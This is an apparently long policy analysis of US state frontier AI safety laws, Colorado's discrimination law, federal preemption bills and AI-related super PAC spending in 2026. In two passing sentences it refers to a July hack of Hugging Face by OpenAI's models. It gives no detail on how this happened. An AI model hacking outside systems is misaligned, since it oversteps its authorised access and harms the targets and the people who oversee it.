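After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for a framework. Wiener rewrote his bill, SB 53, around their June 2025 report, so Newsom could sign it without contradicting his veto message. The experts had also emphasised independent evaluation of safety practices, but the legislature removed that recommendation along with the 2030 audits. The industry prevailed over the experts when they disagreed about an expensive requirement. Lower costs therefore explain the passage of SB 53 better than a new coalition does, since unions, safety groups and small companies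 such as Elicit and Depict.ai had supported both bills.

### New York rewrites the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a campaign for a veto. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like RAISE.

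A New York governor can sign a bill in return for the legislature's promise to amend it later (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Governor Kathy Hochul did this with the RAISE Act. She opened the negotiations in December with a text copied almost word for word from SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026.

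| | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Hochul's opening offer | Law as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the main duties | More than $100 million of computation | More than $500 million of revenue | More than $500 million of revenue |
| Unreasonably risky models | Ban on release | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

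The legislators won back the shorter deadline and some of the higher fines. They also changed a few words of the Californian text, so that developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, rather than only how they "approach" them. The amended law omits California's whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

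New York's most important addition may be a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Under the final text (New York State Senate, 2026), the office can impose further reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so the state can tighten the law without another vote. Wiener had given up a similar office in 2024 to save SB 1047. Developers pay for the New York office, whereas California's justice department expects to spend about $2 million a year of public money enforcing SB 53. If New York's office cost the same and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000 a year. The companies would hardly notice the expense, but the state would gain a permanent staff with a reason to defend the law.

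The revenue test was a serious loss for the sponsors. Their bill would have covered well-funded start-ups with no sales, and some developers in China, which City & State says generally have lower revenue. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a further provision that counted "distilled" models, which learn from a larger model or its output, as frontier models if their computation cost more than $5 million. The amendment excluded all these companies from the main duties. They could then enjoy the benefits of a safer industry while leaving the main costs to others, so someone worried about free riding should have fought to keep them in.

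Hochul's stated reason was that the bill created broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But The American Prospect reported that Ron Conway, an investor who had opposed the bill for months, and Tech:NYC, a local industry group, had recently held fundraisers for her.

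Lobbying does not explain the whole text of the RAISE Act. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cites sources who said that Governor Hochul's offer went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group preferred some of the original wording. A simpler explanation is that she wanted New York's law to match California's. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025) reported that after signing, she called it part of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment because it reduced differences between states. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the law, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

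The amendments also postponed the law's start from March 2026, 90 days after it became law, to 1 January 2027. The San Francisco Public Press pointed out that this left California's as the only such law in force for at least nine more months.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, a step that California and New York had avoided. The bill passed unanimously in the House and nearly unanimously in the Senate, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes definitions and thresholds that closely follow California's and New York's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins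 Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York.

New York's bill also once contained an audit requirement, but the amended law does not. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the requirement's removal to negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence" after the legislature had passed the bill. MultiState dates the removal to an earlier amendment.

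The Illinois audit checks only whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, not whether the framework is adequate or the model is safe. This gives developers a reason to promise little, since a company that promises to test every model for help with biological weapons can fail an audit if it misses one, while a company that promises to test "where appropriate" will probably pass. The NYU center says several published frameworks are already too vague to audit, and wants states to set minimum standards for them.

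NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 315, arguing that there were no certified auditors or accepted methods. TechNet made a similar complaint in committee. The Springfield Business Journal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The companies bound by the law did not support it as a group, or at least the associations representing many technology companies did not. That fits distributional conflict better than a shared wish for a binding rule.

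OpenAI supported the Illinois bill after opposing SB 1047 and SB 53. The Illinois bill required much less than SB 1047, and OpenAI already had to publish a framework in California. The company may also have preferred to help write the rules once it was clear that states would keep passing them. A change in whether its rivals were regulated cannot explain the shift, because all three measures covered its main American rivals. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July cannot explain it either, because the Illinois legislature had already finished with the bill.

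California turned to auditing again in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405, which OpenAI and Anthropic both backed. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, and SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify developers and given the certified ones some legal protection. This approach could address the trade associations' complaint in Illinois that there were no recognised auditors. It could also serve the developers' interests, since a company that paid for a certificate would get protection from lawsuits that it would not get by simply submitting to inspection. The distributional question is who chooses the certifiers and how much protection they can give.

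### Why each state acted alone

California, New York and Illinois all acted without waiting for other states or for Congress, contrary to the strong version of the collective action theory. StateScoop quotes Illinois Governor Pritzker as saying he signed because the federal government was "unwilling to step in", so states had to protect people themselves. A conditional cooperator would have treated that inaction as a reason to hold back.

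These state laws are weaker evidence against free riding than they seem, because a state loses very little by passing a frontier law alone. As with SB 1047, a developer could avoid the law only by giving up the state's customers. Illinois has about 3.7% of the country's population, so leaving would cost a developer with $1 billion in annual US sales about $37 million a year. The Future Society's highest estimate for an outside evaluation is roughly $500,000, so Illinois could expect developers to stay and pay for one.

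Illinois could act alone at almost no cost to itself because hardly any of the burden fell on companies based there. Developers in San Francisco would pay for an audit whose benefits Illinois residents would share. California, where those developers employ people and pay taxes, had dropped its audit requirement the year before. The states' choices therefore match the location of the costs, as distributional conflict predicts. New York fits this explanation less well because it weakened its law even though it is not home to the largest frontier developers. However, investors and technology companies have plenty of influence there.

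New York had another reason not to act, because California already required developers to publish their safety frameworks, and New York officials could read them there. Transformer's sources called a New York copy largely redundant, and one of them saw little difference between signing Hochul's version and vetoing the bill. A state that only wanted to free ride would have relied on California. But SB 53 keeps incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use out of public view, so New York needed its own law to be sure of receiving them. Its law would also remain in force if California repealed or weakened SB 53.

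### What the copying shows

A developer has good reason to prefer identical state laws, because it can then use one safety framework for all of them. Suppose a framework costs $1 million to write and maintain, and each state's extra filings cost $50,000. Complying with three identical laws would cost $1.15 million, while complying with three laws that each require a different framework would cost $3.15 million.

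A second identical law adds only 5% of F to a company's costs, so a company that failed to stop California's law had little reason to spend heavily opposing a copy elsewhere. Copying is therefore a concession to the industry as well as convenient for legislators. It does expose companies to fines in more states. A false statement about the same model could bring fines of up to $1 million each in California, New York and Illinois, and a repeat offence could bring up to $7 million in total. But even $7 million is only 1.4% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

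It is less clear that the states were coordinating with each other. None of their laws delays a duty until other states adopt it. California and New York allow their agencies to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but these clauses do not cover other states' rules. A developer may have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. If the states had planned to share the work, they would probably have accepted each other's reports.

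The small differences between the laws look more like competition for political credit. Hochul said that New York was "setting the national standard". Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored RAISE in the state senate, called it the strongest law in the country. Pritzker called his law the "most-protective-in-the-nation". A governor can copy another state's text, add one stricter duty and truthfully claim to have gone further. This resembles the method of Wilson's policy entrepreneurs, although they usually rely on a disaster and these politicians had none. The political reward is also uncertain, as Alex Bores, who sponsored RAISE in the state assembly, lost his race for Congress in 2026.

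Most of the 50 states have not adopted frontier laws, so three adoptions are weak evidence that the laws will spread everywhere. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees who disclose problems, but he withdrew it in 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia plans to bring it back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats gained six governorships and took full control of six more states that month. Some of the new majorities may be receptive to frontier laws. All three governors who signed such laws are Democrats, but the wide margins in California and Illinois suggest that party loyalty was not the main reason the bills passed.

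### Colorado's law and its many payers

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It covered AI systems that helped make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, insure or lend to. It imposed duties on the developers of these systems and on deployers, including employers, landlords, banks and hospitals. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026) lists risk management programmes and annual impact assessments among the requirements. The law exempted some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the most burdensome duties, but it covered much more of the state's economy than SB 53 does in California.

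California officially estimated that a privacy risk assessment would cost a business $6,768. Colorado has about 15% of California's population, so if 15% as many businesses had needed a similar assessment as in California, about 7,850 businesses would have paid roughly $53 million in total. If ten frontier developers had each paid $1.1 million, the highest paperwork estimate for New York's bill, their total would have been $11 million.

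Colorado's 2024 law was vulnerable even though its costs were spread over thousands of businesses, each with too little at stake to pay for a campaign alone. Olson's argument seems to predict that such a law would be safe. But businesses are much better organised than citizens, because many already pay dues to chambers of commerce and industry associations, and they employ voters in every legislator's district. Colorado legislators had to justify the law to local employers such as hospitals, while Illinois legislators can vote to audit OpenAI without hurting an employer in their districts.

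Colorado's AI law was contested for most of its existence. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis spent two years urging legislators to revise it. The state postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiations between groups that wanted more consumer protection and groups worried about the burden on companies with staff or customers in the state.

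In April 2026, xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act. The suit relied on the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the law forced developers to discriminate but allowed them to discriminate to promote diversity. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports that a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement three days later. The state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

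No court had yet ruled on whether the 2024 law was constitutional (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The governor's complaints and the first delay came before the suits, so the suits cannot explain the initial pressure on the law. But they probably explain why legislators settled in a few weeks what they had argued about for two years. If legislators had waited, they might have lost both the law and the chance to choose its replacement.

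Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes the new law's requirements for transparency, documentation and consumer rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision. The new law lowers each business's compliance costs by dropping the old law's risk programmes, annual assessments and bias audits, but it still applies to a large number of the businesses the old one covered. This counts against the idea that the old law was repealed only because so many businesses had to bear its costs.

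Collective action also helps explain what happened in Colorado. Colorado was the first state with such a law, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025. Taft reports fears that technology companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. The state has only about 1.7% of the country's population, so a company selling hiring software could refuse customers there and keep almost all of its market. If twenty states had adopted the same text, refusing their customers would have been much less attractive.

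However, this reasoning applies better to software companies than to deployers. A Denver hospital competes mainly with other Colorado hospitals, which the law also bound. EPIC notes that Polis also supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have stopped other states from sharing Colorado's burden, so his support for it is odd if his main worry was acting alone.

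The wide spread of costs is probably the best explanation for the steady pressure to weaken Colorado's law, but comparison with the frontier laws can't isolate its effect because the laws also differ in subject. Colorado regulated discrimination, on which the Trump administration had strong views, and the frontier laws do not. The Justice Department might still have intervened against a law on hiring software that bound only five large companies.

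| Law | Who pays | Main duty | Supporters | Opponents | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mostly those with more than $500 million in revenue; taxpayers fund enforcement | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Anthropic, safety groups, unions | Technology associations, CalChamber | OpenAI asked for a tougher law in August 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same developers, which also fund enforcement | The same, with incident reports within 72 hours | OpenAI and Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, technology associations | Lost its ban on risky models and most of its fines; start moved to January 2027 |
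| Illinois SB 315 | The same developers | The same, with an annual audit from 2028 | OpenAI, Anthropic, safety groups | Technology associations | Not yet in force at the end of 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and many deployers | Manage and assess the risk of discrimination | Consumer and privacy groups | Business groups, xAI, the Justice Department; Polis sought changes | Delayed, then replaced by a notice-based law |

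Opponents cut back both RAISE and Colorado's law between passage and the date they were due to start. No company had yet complied, no auditor had been paid and no official was employed to enforce either law, so policy feedback had little chance to create defenders. SB 53 took effect intact after a gap of only three months. New York's law, Illinois's law and Colorado's replacement all start on 1 January 2027. Developers in Illinois do not face an audit until a year later, which gives the associations that opposed the audit requirement another legislative session to try to remove it.

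## The fight over federal preemption and the 2026 elections

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. A federal "ceiling" stops states from going further than Congress, while a "floor" overrides only weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in place. One company might want preemption because it accepts safety rules but prefers a single set to fifty. Another might want it because a weak federal law would free it from strict state laws. Both would complain publicly about a patchwork of state laws, so their response to a federal rule that is both uniform and strict would be better evidence of their motives, but the first preemption proposals did not include such a rule.

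### Overriding the states without Congress

In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted with the majority once the measure was sure to lose. But the proposal was very one-sided. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), it would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

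President Trump then tried to restrain the states through the executive branch. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some of the money in a federal broadband programme. On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework for legislation that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a federal regulatory scheme preempts a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

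None of these measures was a statute. According to Broadband Breakfast, the privacy group EPIC argued throughout that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws. But pressure can work even if its legal basis is doubtful. Colorado replaced its AI law within weeks of the Justice Department joining xAI's lawsuit against the law.

Utah gave in to the White House without being sued. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill, and considered it "unfixable". The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). HB 286 had the same computation thresholds, revenue thresholds and incident-reporting deadline as California's law. An administration worried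 mainly about inconsistent state laws had little reason to fight it so hard, although the bill also required child protection plans for some chatbots, which California's law does not. Party loyalty doesn't explain the opposition well either, because Fiefia is a Republican who beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June, by 69.5% to 30.5%.

### The June draft

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. Bullock reports that she did so because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. On 4 June they released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, to collect comments before introducing a bill (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American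 AI Act*, 2026). In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Independent organisations would audit these developers under federal rules. In return, the draft would preempt, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

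Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the federal half of this trade was better than anything the states had. In Illinois, developers will hire and pay their own auditors, and no agency has explicit power to write detailed rules for the audits, so a strict auditor could lose customers to a lenient one. The federal draft would have let an agency license auditors and revoke the licences of bad ones. The Commerce Department could also have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

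It was much less clear which state laws the draft would displace. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override laws such as Illinois's new audit law. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

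Bullock found no existing preemption law that used the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have had no precedent for interpreting it. He expected them to judge a state law by its effect. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court rejected California's ban on selling certain meat because the ban effectively controlled how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law already regulated. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might be preempted if a company could comply only by training its model differently. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's replacement law and parts of a Texas law, including its ban on developing AI in order to produce child sexual abuse material.

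### Why safety groups rejected the draft

Brad Carson, president of the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, also opposed it but praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

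The safety groups responded this way even though the draft would have given them the federal audits and incident reports they had wanted for years. Bullock's explanation is that it would also have blocked future state laws, which he thought was too much to give up. States had found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and he expected the risks to become harder to deny, so states would probably adopt laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that had been impossible in 2026. He concluded that the draft was the best federal framework yet but would do more harm than good as written.

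In *The Flood*, Leicht attributes the rejection to tactics. Safety groups believed that time was on their side and that a later Congress would offer better terms. They had also fought the 2025 moratorium in a broad alliance with child safety groups, unions and right-wing populists. Most of these allies had little to gain from audits of frontier developers, and some would have lost state laws they cared about. If the safety groups had accepted the draft, they could hardly have expected the same allies to help them next time. The alliance therefore depended on a kind of conditional cooperation among the rule's supporters, while the collective action explanation concerns cooperation among the companies and governments that the rule would burden.

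Leicht liked the draft. The campaign against it ignored its safety provisions, and one advertisement from Americans for Responsible Innovation showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht fears that politicians will learn from the campaign to avoid compromises on AI safety altogether. Some may, but Trahan kept working on the bill.

### From a ceiling to a floor

On 23 July, seven weeks after the June draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It rewrote the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department and omitted the rest. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as the original sponsors.

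The new bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. Despite the word "new," the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

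Bullock had predicted that most safety groups would accept or at least tolerate a bill that preempted state laws only where it put federal rules in their place. Several did, including Encode and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which welcomed the new version in *What They're Saying*, published by Lori Trahan's office. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". This is good evidence that the breadth of preemption had been a real objection, because Bullock named the condition before the sponsors met it. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models that July may also have helped the bill win support.

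The FRONTIER Act is also stricter than the state laws it would displace. It sorts developers into three tiers using their revenue and spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; an annual compliance audit |
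| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Let a licensed verifier assess at any time whether its precautions are adequate |

Unlike an Illinois auditor, the federal verifier would judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that its models' benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a single 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million in California. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

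Developers might value the limits on that last power. An emergency order would expire after 45 or 90 days, the secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer requested one, and federal officials would have no other way to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. On 12 June, the administration had used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. A developer that fears more orders like this has a selfish reason to support the FRONTIER Act, even if it does not care whether the law binds its rivals.

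On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan released an outline that changed the preemption clause again, replacing it with "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws survive. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might advance the new version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal duties in exchange |
|---|---|---|
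| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI, for ten years | Essentially none |
| June 2026 draft | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, for three years | Published frameworks, incident reports, audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | The same, with licensed verifiers and emergency orders |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | The same, with extra duties for AI systems that help build new models |

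### Do many state laws need one standard?

At a panel on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), criticized state online safety rules that require a company to check its users' ages but restrict the personal information it can use to do so. He also warned that states might define AI products differently and that small businesses might leave the most difficult states, Keith reports.

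These complaints describe a coordination problem, like drivers' need to keep to the same side of the road. An agreed standard is enough to solve it, without the penalties that a prisoner's dilemma requires. But AI companies care far more about which safety rule they follow than drivers do about which side they use.

Suppose that one developer faces these yearly costs. The figures are invented.

| | Light national rule | Differing state rules | Strict national rule |
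|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safety duties | $1 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Extra cost of inconsistency | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| Total | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million |

The developer can truthfully complain that inconsistent state rules cost it $1 million a year, but it will still oppose the strict national rule because it prefers the state rules to that one. It would accept the strict rule if inconsistency cost it $3 million, or if it thought binding its rivals to strict precautions was worth $2 million. So a company that accepts a strict uniform rule either loses a lot of money to inconsistency or values the rule's effects, while a company that accepts only a light one may mainly want cheaper duties.

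Inconsistency between state laws probably adds little cost for frontier developers at present, because the three states' frontier laws are so alike. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. Very few of those laws were about frontier safety.

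The FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws on frontier AI, which already largely agree, and leave alone the laws on AI use and children's safety, whose differences cause more trouble. Consistency therefore cannot be the main reason the preemption clause covers the laws it does. Child safety groups and unions would have fought for the laws on use and children's safety, as they did in June, while the frontier laws had fewer supporters.

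The July version of the bill was a useful test because it combined a strict rule with a ceiling. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising it, none of them an AI developer or an industry association. At least two, AVERI and Fathom, promote the kind of independent verification the bill would require. This is weak evidence about the companies, since politicians choose whom to quote and a company may support a bill quietly. The companies' behaviour on other measures is stronger evidence.

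| Group | What it has asked for or supported | Would it accept a strict uniform rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own draft federal bill; Illinois's audits | Yes |
| OpenAI | A shield from state laws in 2025; Illinois's audits and a tougher California law in 2026 | Probably now, though not in 2025 |
| CCIA | One national approach; no mandatory audits in Illinois | Not clear |
| Andreessen Horowitz | A national law to override state laws | Only a light one, judging by its political spending |

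CCIA's response to the FRONTIER Act would be the most informative, because the Act would have the government license auditors and set standards for them. If CCIA's real objection to the Illinois audit was the lack of certified auditors and accepted methods, it should have viewed the Act more favorably. At the December panel, Schruers still wanted lawmakers to define what an AI audit measures before requiring one.

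Trahan's floor is a less useful test because even a company that sincerely wanted a single standard would have a good reason to oppose it, since any state could still go further.

### Two election funds

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, took opposite sides in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Public First, which launched some months later, wanted stronger safeguards. Each network had one arm supporting Democrats and another supporting Republicans (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

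Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, each gave Leading the Future $25 million. Their combined $75 million is more than the $54 million the network is known to have spent. This fits Olson's theory well, since a few donors had very large stakes.

Public First is harder to explain that way, since a lower risk of catastrophe is a public good. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. Such a gift can still free up the network's other money for elections. Anthropic may gain commercially from rules that cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic. Leicht expects much more money from employees of AI companies, many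 of whom worry about the risks and will become rich when those companies sell shares to the public. Material interest cannot explain why they would pay for rules that might lower the value of their own shares.

Beliefs divided OpenAI as well. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future a second $25 million but backed out after many of his own employees objected, NDTV Profit reports. In mid-October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, announced that he would not donate again. He had opposed New York's RAISE Act, so he may not have changed his mind about regulation. Democrats were doing well in the polls, which gave an investor other reasons to leave, and he launched a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and the party.

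Reports of the two networks' spending differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| Over $63 million | Public First's spending on the midterms | Public First's own figures, in NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | The tracker Tech Influence Watch, in Stan's article |
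| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on primaries | Sledge, from federal election records |

The first two amounts add up to at least $117 million, $38 million more than the tracker found. Part of the gap is spending on state races, including more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Republican candidate for governor of Florida. The rest may be staff, polling and advertisements about issues instead of candidates, which groups can count in their own totals but a tracker cannot assign to a seat. Nobody has independently checked Public First's figure, so $79 million is the safer estimate of what the AI groups spent on congressional races.

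That was a lot for a single issue but modest compared with other political spending in 2026. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

### The Bores primary

The June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district was by far the most expensive contest. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

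Leading the Future could claim a victory after spending about half as much as its opponent. But Leicht points out that Lasher had been the presumptive nominee from the start. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so although voters rejected the most prominent author of an AI safety law, they did not choose an opponent of such laws. We cannot tell whether either side's money changed the result.

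The money may have mattered more outside New York. Leading the Future hoped to copy the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted strict rules and so frightened others. Public First had to defend Bores partly to keep its rival from gaining a reputation for punishing candidates in the same way. Leicht reports that congressional leaders began encouraging members to avoid taking any position on AI. Such a threat would help opponents of regulation even if it never decided an election, so win rates would not measure its effect.

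### What the results can and cannot tell us

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85%) had won when NDTV Profit reported the results, with two races still undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates (59%) won. These success rates are weak evidence of which group was more effective.

Leading the Future spent most of its general election money in safe seats. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight had a 50% chance. The group would then expect about 43 winners even if its money had no effect. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A group can still benefit from backing likely winners, because a member of Congress may be more willing to meet a donor. Public First also backed candidates in safe seats, including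 Scott Wiener, who won in reliably Democratic San Francisco.

The national swing to the Democrats also makes the close races hard to interpret. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Leading the Future spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the report, on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname suggests that AI hurt her, but Republicans also lost in many places where AI money played no part. A fair test would compare candidates of the same party in similar districts, with and without the networks' support.

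Winners do not always agree with the groups that backed them. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails on AI. The network's candidate for governor of Florida won and then supported state AI regulation that its funders oppose.

Exit polls give better evidence that voters cared about AI. In an NBC poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because that question combined two subjects, the 56% may include people who are angry about a data centre's noise or its effect on electricity bills but have no opinion about outside audits of safety frameworks.

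Voters also approved about 40 local measures against data centres. Olson would expect opponents of data centres to organise more easily than supporters of AI safety regulation, because the burdens of a data centre fall on neighbours, while the people who would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe are dispersed. Some politicians are trying to join the two causes. William Lawrence, an incoming House member from Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development.

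### What could pass in 2027

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January. The FRONTIER Act had gained 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, but bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so its supporters will have to introduce it again. The bill will compete with far stricter proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, for example, want to ban AI superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to oversee it.

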